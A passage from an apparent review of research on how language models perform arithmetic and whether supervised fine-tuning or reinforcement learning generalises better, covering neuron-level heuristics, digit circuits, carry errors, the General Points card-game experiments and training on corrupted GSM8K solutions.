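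Copying is usually correct at this point in a solution, because the number after the marker in a GSM8K solution repeats the result of the last step. A person asked to fill it in would probably copy it too. Liu's test covers only this final step, not how the models calculate while writing a solution. Kudo, Aoki and colleagues (2026) studied that earlier stage on multi-step arithmetic and reached the conclusion in their title, *LLMs Faithfully and Iteratively Compute Answers During CoT*. Both findings can be true if a model calculates 72 while writing the steps and then copies it.

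When the models wrote their own solutions, their final answers matched the last number in the steps about 97% of the time overall, and at least 90% of the time when the answer was wrong. Liu takes this as further evidence of the shortcut, but a model that made a mistake in its last calculation and then restated the result would produce the same match.

Two larger models were more selective about what they copied. Qwen2.5-7B copied a new wrong number in 9.5% of cases, and Llama 3.1 8B in 4.5% to 31.7%, depending on the kind of number. Corrupting the intermediate steps lowered Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy by 19.6 points, so it relied on them more than the 1-billion-parameter version did. Liu calls these results preliminary because they come from only two models.

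Liu also found this copying in the base models, before any instruction training, so the study doesn't show that SFT causes it. Having the right answer in the solution raised the base Qwen model's accuracy by 73 points, even when the other numbers were wrong. In Gemma, instruction training increased this effect from about 34 points to 54, but instruction training often combines SFT with other methods, so the increase can't be attributed to SFT alone. The copying could well come from pretraining, where it would lower the loss on any text that repeats a result.

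### Many narrow rules

Neither experiment shows how a model adds 48 and 24 to get 72. Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) examined this kind of single calculation in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, with 226 − 68 = 158 as their main example. They studied Llama 3 8B in most detail, along with Llama 3 70B, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J. None of the models had extra training in arithmetic. Each number was a single token, so the models had to produce the whole answer at once.

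Activation patching on individual neurons, the smallest computing units in a layer, showed that few of them mattered. In the middle and later layers of Llama 3 8B, about 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5%, were enough to reproduce most of the model's arithmetic. Many responded to a simple pattern in the numbers. One was active for subtractions with a result between 150 and 180 and raised the scores of answers in that range. Others responded to an even first number or to a result with a particular remainder. A program matched 91% of the most important neurons to at least one such pattern.

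Several rules of this kind can together give 158, though no single one does. The even numbers between 150 and 180 that leave a remainder of 3 when divided by 5 are 158, 168 and 178. A second range rule, say for results between 130 and 165, would leave only 158. Each neuron adds a little to the scores of the answers that fit its pattern instead of eliminating the others, and the model gives the answer with the highest total. Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics".

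Researchers tested the explanation by switching neurons off. Switching off all the neurons for one pattern lowered accuracy on problems that fitted the pattern from about 95% by an average of 29 percentage points. Accuracy on other problems fell less. The model still solved some of the problems that fitted the pattern, as would be expected if other rules also supported the right answer. Switching off neurons from all the patterns that fitted a particular problem lowered accuracy much more than switching off the same number of unrelated neurons.

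On average, the problems the model got wrong matched more of these neurons than the ones it solved, so its errors didn't come from a lack of rules. However, the neurons gave the right answer slightly less support on the problems it got wrong. This comparison used only 50 problems of each kind.

Pretraining checkpoints of Pythia show that the rules developed gradually. They already accounted for most of the model's arithmetic at the earliest checkpoint that could calculate well. As with copying, the method was in place before any fine-tuning. *Language Models Are Symbolic Learners in Arithmetic* (Deng et al.) similarly describes multiplication as a growing hierarchy of symbol patterns rather than a learned algorithm.

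It's debatable whether this collection of rules is a shortcut. Rules about ranges and remainders are true of the numbers they cover, unlike a rule that "every" means multiplication. Together, the rules also get most answers right. The collection would be a shortcut if it failed on numbers unlike those in training, but Nikankin and colleagues tested only numbers small enough to fit in one token.

### Separate circuits for each digit

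Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues (2025), in *Modular Arithmetic*, found a more orderly structure in the same Llama models. They identified groups of neurons, which they called circuits, that each respond to the calculation in one digit column. For 347 + 231 = 578, one circuit would handle 7 + 1, another 4 + 3 and another 3 + 2. Llama 3 reads 347 as one token, so the input doesn't show the separate digits.

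In a test of the units circuit, the model was given 347 + 231, which is 578, but the values of its units neurons were replaced with those from 261 + 512 = 773. The model answered 573, which has the first two digits of 578 and the last digit of 773.

Across 200 additions with Llama 3 8B, the swap changed the answer to exactly the expected number 51% of the time for the units, 33% for the tens and 68.5% for the hundreds. With Llama 3 70B, the rates were 24%, 15% and 33.5%. Still, when alternatives to the original answer became more probable, most of the increase went to the expected one, which suggests that the neurons are organised by digit.

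The main tests used only sums without carries. In a further experiment, Baeumel and colleagues took the units circuit's values from 347 + 415 = 762, where 7 + 5 produces a carry, and inserted them into 347 + 231 = 578. If the units circuit also passed on the carry, the answer should have changed to 582. The probability of 572 rose much more than that of 582, so the model seems to handle carries outside the units circuit.

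The two accounts mostly don't conflict. A number's units digit determines whether it is even and what remainder it leaves when divided by 5. A neuron that responds to even results is therefore responding to the units digit, and one that responds to results from 900 to 999 is responding to the hundreds digit. Baeumel and colleagues looked at the most sensitive neurons in each circuit and found many such rules, usually in the expected circuit. They describe this as a small exploratory analysis.

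The two studies still differ on how the rules fit together. Nikankin and colleagues describe an unordered collection, while the swaps suggest that the model groups at least some rules by column. Some rules involve more than one column, though. A rule for the range from 150 to 180, for example, depends on both the hundreds and the tens. The circuits are also far larger than the set of 200 neurons per layer. For addition in Llama 3 8B, each takes up about 60% of a layer's neurons on average. Nikankin and colleagues selected neurons by their effect on the answer, while the circuit study selected them by how well their activity distinguished one digit calculation from another. Many neurons in the circuits may therefore carry information about a digit without doing much to produce it.

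### The errors that remain

A model's errors can also give clues to its method. In *The Shape of Addition*, Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had Qwen3-4B add three ten-digit numbers and found that its wrong digits were often off by one. They attribute this to how the model estimates carries. In 123 + 392 + 136, the tens column adds up to 14 and the units column to 11. Together they contribute 1.4 + 0.11 = 1.51 to the hundreds column, which rounds down to a carry of 1. A small error in the model's estimate would leave that carry unchanged, but if the true value were 1.98, a small error could push the estimate past 2 and make the hundreds digit too large by one.

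The errors clustered where the value was close to a whole number. When the model's output was wrong, Wen and colleagues could often still read the correct digit from its internal state. These mistakes look like an imprecise version of the right calculation rather than a different rule.

Bolton, Tilaye and Day (2026), in *Close enough?*, found that when Qwen3.5-2B got the tens digit of a product wrong, the wrong digit had the same parity as the correct one 92.7% of the time, compared with about 44% expected by chance. For 47 × 36 = 1692, it would be much more likely to replace the 9 with a 7 than with an 8. This would make sense if the model had a reliable rule for parity but less reliable rules for the exact digit. Llama and Gemma models of similar size showed no such pattern, though they were also much less accurate.

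Larger models make carrying errors too, at least on long sums. In *AI-rithmetic* (2026), Bie, Dick and colleagues asked several leading models of 2025 to add two numbers of up to 100 digits and write only the answer. Two kinds of error together accounted for 87.9% of Claude Opus 4.1's mistakes, 62.9% of GPT-5's and 92.4% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's. In a close carry error, the model carries when a column adds up to 9 or fails to carry when it adds up to 10. In a misalignment error, it shifts one of the numbers sideways before adding.

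The close carry errors looked largely random and independent of one another. If a model has a 2% chance of error at each close carry, it gets a sum with 15 of them right about 74% of the time (0.98¹⁵). The assumption of independent errors approximately matched where the first error occurred in many of the models' answers.

Misalignment errors were partly related to tokens. GPT-5, like Llama 3.1, splits long numbers into groups of three digits from the left, and it was more accurate when the number of digits was a multiple of three. This is an effect of how numbers are split rather than a token artifact. Splitting every number into single digits isn't an obvious fix, because models that did so made more misalignment errors overall. Letting Gemini 2.5 Pro run code removed nearly all its errors, and the few that remained came from not using the code or from miscopying its result.

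In *Even GPT-5.2 Can't Count to Five*, Sato (2026) looked for the smallest multiplication that a model gets wrong when it gives only the answer. GPT-5.2 was right for every pair of numbers up to 126, but answered 10314 instead of 10414 for 127 × 82. Someone who added 127 × 80 = 10160 and 127 × 2 = 254 but forgot a carry would make the same mistake. Sato also compared Qwen2.5 models of different sizes. The smallest was more accurate on problems whose numbers were common in web text, which suggests memorisation, but this link almost disappeared in the largest models.

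*LLM Mental Math* (sanand0, 2025, last updated June 2026), an informal check, found that newer models did better. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.3 each multiplied correctly in all 35 attempts, including five at multiplying two nine-digit numbers, a problem no model had solved in May 2025. The attempts covered only seven different problems, so the check could easily miss rare errors like the one Sato found by testing every pair.

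## Does SFT memorise the fixed wording of arithmetic prompts?

Arithmetic training sets often repeat the same instructions in every prompt and change only the numbers. A model can fit such a set without using the instructions, and it may go on ignoring them after they change. Researchers have tested this with a card game whose rules differ between training and test. They have since disagreed about whether SFT itself or the training data causes the models' failures under the new rules.

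### Making 24 from four cards

In General Points, the player gets four playing cards and must combine their values into an expression equal to 24, using each card exactly once. An ace counts as 1. During training, the jack, queen and king all count as 10. In the test they have other values, and the prompt includes the new rule.

Suppose the cards are an ace, a 3, a king and a 6. Under the training rule, the king counts as 10, so one correct answer is (10 × 3) − (6 ÷ 1) = 24. If the king counts as 13, the same expression gives 33, and the player needs a different one, such as 6 × (13 − 1) ÷ 3. The model has to list the cards, then their values, then the formula, so we can tell from its answer whether it misread the king or made an arithmetic mistake.

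When face cards count as 10, the game has only 715 different combinations of four card values. A training set of 10,000 hands repeats most of the solvable combinations several times, so a high score on the ordinary game could come partly from memorised formulas.

### The case against SFT

Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025) introduced the game in *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*. They used Llama-3.2-Vision-11B, and in one version of the task they described the cards in text. A first round of SFT taught the model the answer format. They then trained one copy with more SFT and another with RL, using equal computation. In the test, the jack, queen and king counted as 11, 12 and 13. Every test hand contained at least one face card, whereas about a third of ordinary hands have none.

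Under the new rule, the starting model solved 11.5% of the hands. Accuracy rose to 15.0% after RL and fell to 3.4% after SFT.

The evidence that SFT lowered accuracy is stronger than the evidence that RL raised it. Jin, Luan and colleagues (2025) repeated the experiment in *RL Fine-Tuning Heals OOD Forgetting in SFT* and tested their models on 234 hands. If the original test was the same size, SFT's loss of 8.1 points is more than three standard errors, while RL's gain of 3.5 points is about one. RL's gain also depended on letting the model try each hand several times, with a message after each wrong formula. When Chu and colleagues allowed one attempt, RL raised accuracy by about half a point, compared with 6 points when they allowed ten.

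Under the new rule, the model has to treat a king as 13 and calculate with 11, 12 and 13, which never occur in training. A model could therefore apply the new card values correctly and still fail at the arithmetic.

The paper's sample prompts raise another doubt, because the task description gives the new rule but the answer template still counts face cards as 10. This may only be an error in the printed examples. If the test prompts contained it too, a model that used the old values was following one of two conflicting instructions. Both methods would have faced the same conflict, so the conflict alone wouldn't explain the difference between them.

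"Memorise" is also an odd word for what happened. Chu and colleagues define memorisation as producing near-exact copies of training examples, but a model that counts a king as 10 in a new hand is applying an outdated general rule, which is closer to a shortcut.

### Why a constant rule teaches nothing

A model might stop using the rule in the prompt because the SFT loss doesn't require it. When a training hand contains a king, the list of values must contain 10. The model can predict that token by looking up the rule or by turning every king into 10, and both methods can bring the loss on the token to zero. The text of the rule, X, never varies, so it gives no information about any answer token Y, and H(Y | X) = H(Y).

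Now suppose the king counts as 7, 8, 9 or 10 equally often in training. A model that ignores the rule does best by giving each value a probability of 0.25. Its loss at that token is then log 4 ≈ 1.39, while a model that uses the rule can still reach a loss of zero.

The same argument applies to RL, though. If kings always count as 10, a formula earns the same reward whether the model read the rule or assumed it. A constant rule can explain why neither method teaches a model to read the prompt, but not why SFT did more damage than RL to an ability the starting model already had.

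### Scoring answers by the old rule

Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025), in *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, tested whether models kept applying the rule from training after it changed. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B on 10,000 card hands in which face cards were worth 10. The training answers had no chain of thought. Two of the tests changed the value of all face cards, to 5 in one and 7 in the other. Ordinary 5s and 7s occur in training, so these tests change the rule without introducing new numbers.

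They also built a "fake" environment, in which the prompt gives a new value for the face cards but the program scores the answer by the old one. A model that uses the new value should fail this test, while one that ignores it should do about as well as it did in training.

Llama solved 71% of hands under the training rule and none when face cards were worth 5 or 7. In the fake test it scored 68% by still using the training rule, so it could still play the game but almost completely ignored the rule in the prompt. Harder arithmetic can't explain this result, because difficulty with the new hands wouldn't make the model solve them under the old rule.

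This is a token artifact, since K counts as 10 in every training example although nothing about the letter makes it 10. It is much clearer evidence of an artifact under SFT than the arithmetic scores of Shuieh and colleagues, which didn't fall as contamination rose. But none of these card game experiments included DPO or KTO, so they can't show whether preference-based training would have been safer.

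Qwen behaved differently, scoring 61% under the training rule, 23% and 25% with the new values, and only 1% in the fake test. It rarely gave the answer to the old game, so always counting kings as 10 can't explain most of its failures. Lin, Sang and colleagues also measured how often the models used the right card values in a legal formula. This rate started high in Llama and then fell quickly, but stayed moderate in Qwen.

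Qwen can depend on fixed wording in one task and much less in another, so the difference doesn't come from a general immunity in Qwen. The same kind of test on Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets, used new names for the moves "up", "down", "left" and "right". After training on the original names, Qwen never succeeded with the new ones but scored 93% in the fake version.

### Varying the rule and writing out the steps

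Next, Lin, Sang and colleagues changed the training data but kept the SFT loss the same. They varied the values of the face cards (for example, all 8, all 9, or 7, 8 and 9) and stated each problem's rule in its prompt. Separately, they kept the values at 10 but trained on answers with a chain of thought. They also combined the two changes, and trained other models with GRPO for comparison. Because the untrained models earned almost no reward, they ran ten steps of SFT on chain-of-thought solutions before starting GRPO.

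The table gives the percentage of hands solved. "Fake" is the score under the old rule when the prompt contains a new one.

| Model and training | Training rule | All 5 | All 7 | 11, 12, 13 | Numbers from 14 to 19 | Five cards | Fake |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, answers only | 71 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 68 |
| Llama, varied values | 82 | 64 | 72 | 6 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama, CoT | 96 | 91 | 93 | 86 | 80 | 18 | 0 |
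| Llama, varied values and CoT | 97 | 93 | 93 | 89 | 82 | 23 | 0 |
| Llama, RL | 92 | 87 | 83 | 76 | 65 | 37 | 0 |
| Qwen, answers only | 61 | 23 | 25 | 6 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Qwen, varied values | 78 | 71 | 70 | 7 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Qwen, CoT | 95 | 90 | 90 | 86 | 80 | 26 | 0 |
| Qwen, varied values and CoT | 96 | 93 | 93 | 89 | 84 | 29 | 0 |
| Qwen, RL | 93 | 80 | 87 | 80 | 69 | 22 | 5 |

Varying the values mostly fixed the problem with the rule. Llama's score on new values rose from 0% to 64% and 72%, and its fake score fell from 68% to 0%. It also became slightly better at the ordinary game.

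It barely helped with larger numbers. When face cards counted as 11, 12 and 13, both models stayed at 6% or 7%. One possible reason is that the models were recalling memorised formulas, since only 715 combinations can occur under the training rule. If a king counts as 5, every hand still reduces to one of those combinations, so a model could read the new value and recall a formula. It would have no formula to recall for a hand with a 13. However, the scores would also fit a model whose arithmetic was weak outside the range it had practised.

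Either way, this result changes how we should interpret the original experiment, which used the values 11, 12 and 13. That experiment alone would have made varied training data look nearly useless, even though the data had taught Llama to read the rule.

Adding chain of thought to the answers made the largest difference. Both models then solved 86% of hands under the rule Chu and colleagues had used, and about 80% of hands with numbers from 14 to 19. Five-card hands remained hard, and RL was clearly better than SFT on them for Llama, but not for Qwen.

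The CoT scores don't fit well with the explanation that Lin, Sang and colleagues favour, that a frozen prompt causes the failure. In the CoT experiment without varied values, face cards were still worth 10 in every training prompt, yet Llama scored over 90% with new values and 0% in the fake test. So the form of the answer matters as well. In a written solution, the model can work out what each card is worth before starting on the formula, and a pretrained model may naturally copy that information from the prompt. Written steps were not enough in Sokoban, where Llama scored between 21% and 43% with new names for the moves after CoT training, and at least 95% when the training names varied too.

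The CoT solutions came from another model, Qwen3-8B, which Lin, Sang and colleagues first trained on the game with RL. They had it write 16 solutions to each hand and discarded the wrong ones. Their result therefore shows that SFT can pass on a method that works under new rules, but not that SFT could have produced such a method without RL. The scores may also be slightly high, because the researchers chose each model's best checkpoint by its average score on these same tests, excluding the fake one.

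### Accuracy under the new rule rises and then falls

Chu and colleagues compared models mainly at the end of training. Jin and colleagues tracked Llama-3.2-11B-Vision throughout SFT and found that its accuracy under the new rule peaked at checkpoint 140 of 1,100 and then declined. Accuracy under the old rule kept rising, and the loss on held-out examples of the old rule kept falling, so the usual check for overfitting did not detect the decline.

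They traced the rise and fall to two opposing changes. The model had learned the answer format by checkpoint 50. After that it became worse at turning J, Q and K into 11, 12 and 13, but when it did get the values right, it was increasingly likely to find a correct formula. The better arithmetic outweighed the misread cards at first, but not at later checkpoints.

The evidence from Qwen2.5-7B is noisy. Under the new rule, the model solved 46 of 234 hands at checkpoint 100 and 30 at checkpoint 1,600. The difference is about two standard errors, and choosing the best of many checkpoints by test score exaggerates any peak. In another run, the number of hands solved fell from 38 to 11, which is hard to attribute to chance.

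Jin and colleagues argue that RL mostly restores what SFT has lost and rarely exceeds SFT's early peak. (Misra and colleagues found something similar after SFT on corrupted solutions.) RL raised Qwen's score from 33 to 46 hands when started from checkpoint 800 but lowered it from 42 to 20 when started from checkpoint 1,300, so it isn't safe to assume that RL generalizes either.

Stopping SFT at the peak is a poor remedy because the model has hardly learned the game by then. At checkpoint 100, Qwen had kept more of its flexibility but solved only 47 hands under the old rule, compared with 158 at checkpoint 1,600.

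Training on long chains of thought can reverse this pattern. In *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, scores on several tasks outside the training data fell early, then recovered, and were above their starting level after eight epochs. The paper notes that Chu and colleagues trained without long chains of thought.

One of its experiments used Countdown, an arithmetic game in which players combine given numbers to reach a target, much as in General Points. SFT on long solutions to this game raised Qwen3-14B-Base from 77.8% to 91.5% on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems. Training on a variety of mathematics problems with the long reasoning removed gave only 82.4%. The benefit depended on the model, since InternLM2.5-20B rose only from 53.7% to 54.5% after training on the game. These tests measure whether a skill carries over to new problems, not whether a model can give up a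 rule it has practised, so they can't show whether it would accept a new value for the king.

### Giving SFT as many solutions as RL

Most comparisons also give RL far more solutions to learn from than SFT. Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) removed this difference in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on about 17,000 mathematics problems. RL used eight attempts at each problem, while an ordinary SFT set has one solution per problem. They tested the model on 12 benchmarks outside mathematics, in areas such as science, planning and common sense.

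| Training of Qwen2.5-7B | Average score on the 12 benchmarks |
|---|---|
| None | 33.8 |
| RL | 43.8 |
| SFT, one solution per problem, from Qwen3-14B | 34.9 |
| SFT, one solution per problem, from the RL-trained model | 38.7 |
| SFT, one solution per problem, best mixture | 40.1 |
| SFT, as many solutions as RL, from Qwen3-14B | 36.7 |
| SFT, as many solutions as RL, from the RL-trained model | 43.7 |
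| SFT, as many solutions as RL, best mixture | 44.4 |

SFT needed about 138,000 solutions to match RL's total, and most of them had wrong final answers. The best mixture took 90% of its solutions from the RL-trained model and 10% from Qwen3-14B. Hou and colleagues conclude that SFT can generalise better than RL, but each average has a standard error of about 0.4, so 44.4 and 43.8 are effectively a tie. They didn't measure how much the scores vary between training runs. On a second model, Qwen3-8B-Base, the two methods tied again, with 42.6 for the best SFT mixture and 42.5 for RL.

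Repeating a smaller set of solutions until the amount of training was about the same gave lower scores, so more computation alone didn't produce the improvement. The researchers suggest that a larger set helps because it contains more of the rare ways to solve a problem. To test this, they trained a model on solutions that used only the more common methods. On MMLU-Pro, it solved 40 questions with rare methods, compared with 108 for a model whose data included them. Another language model labelled the methods, so some labels may be wrong. The result resembles the effect of varying the card values.

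The source of the solutions mattered even more than their number. With 138,000 solutions from Qwen3-14B alone, SFT scored only 36.7, despite learning from a larger model. The SFT models that matched RL were mostly imitating a model that RL had already improved. As with the CoT solutions for General Points, this suggests that SFT is a good way to copy what RL has learned, but not that it can replace RL.

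Part of the original gap between RL and SFT on one Qwen3-14B solution per problem may come from answer formatting rather than reasoning. MMLU-Pro and a variant of it account for more than 70% of that gap. The SFT model scored 1.1% on MMLU-Pro, where guessing should give about 10% because each question has ten options. A score so far below chance suggests that the model often failed to give its answer in the form the scoring program expected.

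### Is the objective or the data at fault?

To test whether the data caused the decline, Chu and colleagues repeated SFT with more varied examples, which included failed attempts and the messages that followed them. Accuracy under the new rule still fell, and they blamed "the fundamental nature of SFT training rather than the SFT data". But they had varied the attempts, not the card values. Their experiment shows that this kind of variety doesn't help, but it isn't evidence against the kind that later worked for Llama.

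Jin and colleagues object more specifically that the SFT objective favours one correct formula over others. If the training answer is (10 × 3) − (6 ÷ 1), SFT raises the probability of that formula at the expense of 3 × 10 − 6 × 1, which is just as correct. RL would reward both. The SFT loss does have this property, though a training set could reduce the problem by including several formulas for the same hand.

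The main comparison by Chu and colleagues is better evidence that the SFT objective is at fault. SFT and RL started from the same model and used the same fixed rule, but only SFT clearly lost accuracy under the new rule. An experiment by Lin, Sang and colleagues also supports this explanation. They kept the answers-only data unchanged and added a penalty to the SFT loss for moving too far from the original model. With a weak penalty, Llama's fake score fell from 68% to 0%, so the data alone hadn't forced the model to rely on the old rule. But the penalty was a poor remedy, because accuracy under the training rule fell to 56% and accuracy on the new values reached only 17% and 25%.

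The main evidence for blaming the data comes from changing the data and keeping the loss the same. Varying the card values in training raised Llama's score from 0% to 64% and 72%, so SFT does not necessarily make a model keep applying its training rule when the rule changes. Hou and colleagues' results support the data explanation less directly, because none of their tests changes a rule between training and use.

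Their mathematical analysis suggests how both sides could be partly right. It considers a one-layer model and questions that each have K correct answers, one common in the SFT data and the others rare. RL maximises the total probability of the correct answers and ends up giving each a probability of about 1/K, while SFT matches their frequencies in its data. On new questions where only one of the answers is correct, RL almost always succeeds. SFT does as well if that answer had a frequency of at least 1/log K in training, but is right at most half the time if its frequency was 1/K or less. In this simplified setting, SFT's weakness comes from its objective, but whether it reduces accuracy depends on the training data.

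The card-game experiments fit that division better than either slogan. SFT on bare answers with a constant rule can stop a model from using the rule in its prompt, and RL on the same prompts seems less likely to do so. Training on varied rules or written steps can largely prevent the problem. GSM8K has varied questions and written steps, so the conditions that reduced Llama to 0% were mostly absent when Shuieh and colleagues ran SFT on it. Fixed prompt wording is therefore unlikely to explain their low scores.

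## What happens when the training solutions are wrong?

The solutions in the card game and those with planted words were all correct. Wrong solutions do more direct harm, because a model that reproduces them perfectly gets the arithmetic wrong.

Misra and colleagues measured this harm in OLMo-2-1B, a model with about a billion parameters, and then tested whether RL could repair it.

### One mistake carried through a solution

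To find realistic mistakes, they collected 601 wrong solutions from a trial RL run and sorted them by hand. About 94% fit at least one of the six types listed earlier, such as a false product or a missing step. A program then inserted these mistakes into GSM8K training solutions.

In the problem about brown-eyed students, the program can replace the 6 with 8 and recalculate everything that follows. It can also change the final answer separately, which gives three kinds of corrupted solution:

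| Line | Correct | Wrong steps, wrong answer | Wrong steps, right answer | Right steps, wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students with brown eyes | 6 × 2 = 12 | 8 × 2 = 16 | 8 × 2 = 16 | 6 × 2 = 12 |
| Students in total | 12 × 3/2 = 18 | 16 × 3/2 = 24 | 16 × 3/2 = 24 | 12 × 3/2 = 18 |
| Final answer | 18 | 24 | 18 | 24 |

Each corrupted training set used one type of mistake, one of these three combinations, and either the first or the last equation. The share of corrupted solutions ranged from 10% to 100% in steps of 10 percentage points. The researchers trained a model on each of the 361 configurations, including one with only correct solutions.

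Their scores are pass@2, the percentage of test problems that a model solves in at least one of two attempts. SFT on correct solutions gave 43.61%. The average fell steadily as corruption increased, reaching 13.80% when every solution was corrupted. Before fine-tuning, the model solved 21.99% in a single attempt, so training on fully corrupted data was on average worse than no training.

Shuieh and colleagues did not see arithmetic accuracy decline steadily as their planted cues became more common. We would expect a steady decline from the SFT loss, because it rewards a model for making unpredictable mistakes as often as the training solutions do, just as it does with planted words.

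Mistakes in the first equation of a training solution did more harm than mistakes in the last. But a mistake in the first equation also changes the equations after it, so these solutions contained more wrong numbers. The comparison doesn't show how much of the extra harm came from the mistake's position and how much came from the additional wrong numbers.

The most harmful combination was right steps with a wrong answer, and the least harmful was wrong steps with a right answer. The scoring program checks only the number after the #### marker, which is the number the most harmful solutions got wrong. A model trained on them might still correctly work out 18 in its steps and then write a different number after the marker, so a low score doesn't always mean that the model has lost the ability to calculate.

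### Repair by reinforcement learning

Misra and colleagues then trained every model with GRPO on the original GSM8K problems. For comparison, they ran GRPO without any SFT and after SFT on a handful of three-line examples. In one example, the question is 655 + 115, the single line of working gives the sum as 26, and the final answer is 26.

| Training before GRPO | Before GRPO, pass@2 (%) | After GRPO, pass@2 (%) |
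|---|---|---|
| No SFT | – | 35.00 |
| Correct GSM8K solutions | 43.61 | 60.71 |
| Fully corrupted GSM8K solutions (average) | 13.80 | about 60 |
| Eight three-line examples, right sums | – | 60.93 |
| Eight three-line examples, wrong sums | – | 69.30 |

GRPO brought the average back to about 60% at every level of corruption. Before GRPO, the worst SFT model solved almost nothing and scored 43.57 points below the one trained on correct solutions. After GRPO, no model trained on corrupted GSM8K solutions scored more than 1.83 points below the model that had started from correct ones.

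Such a recovery is possible because GRPO needs only an occasional success. Suppose one attempt in 5,000 is right. GRPO ran for 40,000 steps with eight attempts each, so the model would produce about 64 right answers, and each one would make further right answers more likely.

The model's 8-point higher score after training on eight wrong sums rather than eight right ones probably reflects variation between training runs. Eight examples gave the best score of the six sizes tested for wrong sums, from 8 to 256 examples, and there is no obvious reason why wrong sums should teach a model more than right ones. The safer finding is that a few very short examples, right or wrong, prepared the model for RL at least as well as thousands of full solutions.

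### Does SFT teach form and RL calculation?

Misra and colleagues conclude that SFT teaches form (the layout of a solution), while RL teaches function (the reasoning that leads to the right answer). This fits the scores after GRPO, but not the scores before it. The corrupted solutions had the same layout as the correct ones, so if SFT taught only layout, training on either set should have given about the same accuracy. The accuracies differed by 30 points, so SFT also taught the model something about the content, which RL later replaced.

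Some of the benefit of learning the form may come from the scoring. The scoring program accepts an answer only if it follows the #### marker in an exact pattern, and the model trained with GRPO alone wrote badly formatted solutions. That model scored 35.00% with two attempts but 80.1% with 32, less than 10 points behind the other starting points. It could solve most of the problems, but either did so unreliably or didn't present the answer as required.

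It's also doubtful that RL taught the calculation. According to *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), the technical report on these models, a late stage of their pretraining included the GSM8K training set. The model had already trained on correct versions of the solutions that Misra and colleagues corrupted, so RL may have brought back an ability that SFT had suppressed.

Wang, Dravid and colleagues (2026), in *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*, show how much ability a model can have before RL. They made Olmo-3-7B, a larger and newer relative, begin each reply with a full stop, two line breaks and the word "Okay". This raised its accuracy on MATH500 from 42% to 78% without further training, compared with 75% for a version trained with RL. RL had mostly made such openings more likely. After the first two tokens, the base and RL-trained models made similar predictions when given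 the same preceding text.

Misra and colleagues also found almost no correlation between a model's scores after SFT and after GRPO. But the average scores after GRPO stayed within half a point of one another at all levels of corruption, so there was very little variation to predict. In *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training*, which reports a much larger set of experiments, Kang, Kuchnik and colleagues (2025) found that Llama3-8B's SFT scores explained 43% of the variation in its scores after RL. They too warn against choosing a model by its SFT score, because repeating the SFT data more often raised Qwen3's score after SFT but lowered it after RL.

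The form a model learns from wrong solutions can include problem-solving behaviors as well as layout. Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B before RL on Countdown, a game of reaching a target number. Wrong solutions that included checking results and abandoning failed attempts worked as well as correct ones. Solutions whose chain of thought was empty or filled with placeholder tokens gave no improvement over RL alone. Eight bare sums may be enough for GSM8K because its problems need only a few steps in a fixed direction, whereas Countdown requires a search.

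The reward matters more than any of this, because GRPO scored the attempts against GSM8K's correct answers and so supplied the correct information missing from the SFT data. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Zhu and Kang, 2026) tested what happens when the reward is wrong too, by training Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO on problems whose reference answers were all incorrect. The model scored 9 points lower on MATH500 than one trained with correct answers, and no higher than one rewarded only for putting its answer in a box. Earlier work had reported much smaller losses, but Zhu and Kang found that at least 16% of the supposedly wrong answers in that work's data were right.

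A few errors in the reward are less serious. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) found that performance fell little in most settings when up to 30% of the reference answers were wrong. Some models did much worse at 50%, and Llama learned wrong answers in mathematics almost as fast as right ones.

### Structure and content

*LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar claim about SFT without RL, that the content of a solution's steps hardly matters compared with its structure. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 4,618 long solutions written by another model, then repeated the training with damaged versions of those solutions. The scores are averages over four sets of competition problems.

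| Training solutions | Average score (%) |
|---|---|
| None (before training) | 56.7 |
| Correct | 66.3 |
| Wrong final answers | 63.1 |
| 70% of digits replaced at random | 62.0 |
| All digits replaced at random | 2.7 |
| All steps shuffled | 56.1 |
| All steps replaced by steps from other solutions | 44.5 |

Training on solutions with wrong answers instead of correct ones made a difference of only 3.2 points. This is too small to mean much, since 2.5 of those points come from three problems in the 30-problem AIME competition. Shuffling the steps of the solutions removed the whole benefit of training, even though it left each step intact.

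But the score of 2.7% contradicts the claim that content hardly matters. Replacing 70% of the digits at random still leaves about 37% of them correct, counting those that happen to stay the same, and that was apparently enough to keep the model calculating. When every digit was random, training destroyed an ability the model already had. The distinction between structure and content is also not clean, because even a correct step has the wrong numbers once it is moved to another problem.

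Misra and colleagues' solutions kept their structure, yet SFT on them did far more damage than SFT on Li and colleagues' wrong answers. Model size may explain part of the difference. The kind of error probably matters too, as Chandra, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) found when they fine-tuned smaller models in *Shape of Thought*. Gemma-2-2B solved 29% of GSM8K after training on human-written solutions, 38% after training on correct solutions from a larger model, and 40% after training on solutions from that larger model that ended in wrong answers.

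Many of those wrong solutions were mostly right. The researchers read ten and found only minor problems in six. They also found fundamental flaws in four of ten solutions with correct answers. The benefit disappeared when they trained only on thoroughly flawed solutions to MATH problems, which they had the larger model write. Accuracy was 12% before training, 23% after training with no flawed solutions, 18% when a quarter were flawed and 8% when all were. Useful steps in wrong solutions may also explain why Hou and colleagues got better results after adding 98,000 solutions with wrong answers to 39,000 with right ones.

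A wrong final answer is a poor measure of how harmful a solution is to train on. Misra and colleagues' program carried its mistakes forward, so an early error could make most of a short solution wrong, whereas a capable model's failed attempt may contain dozens of correct steps and one error.

### Which shortcuts a reward can undo

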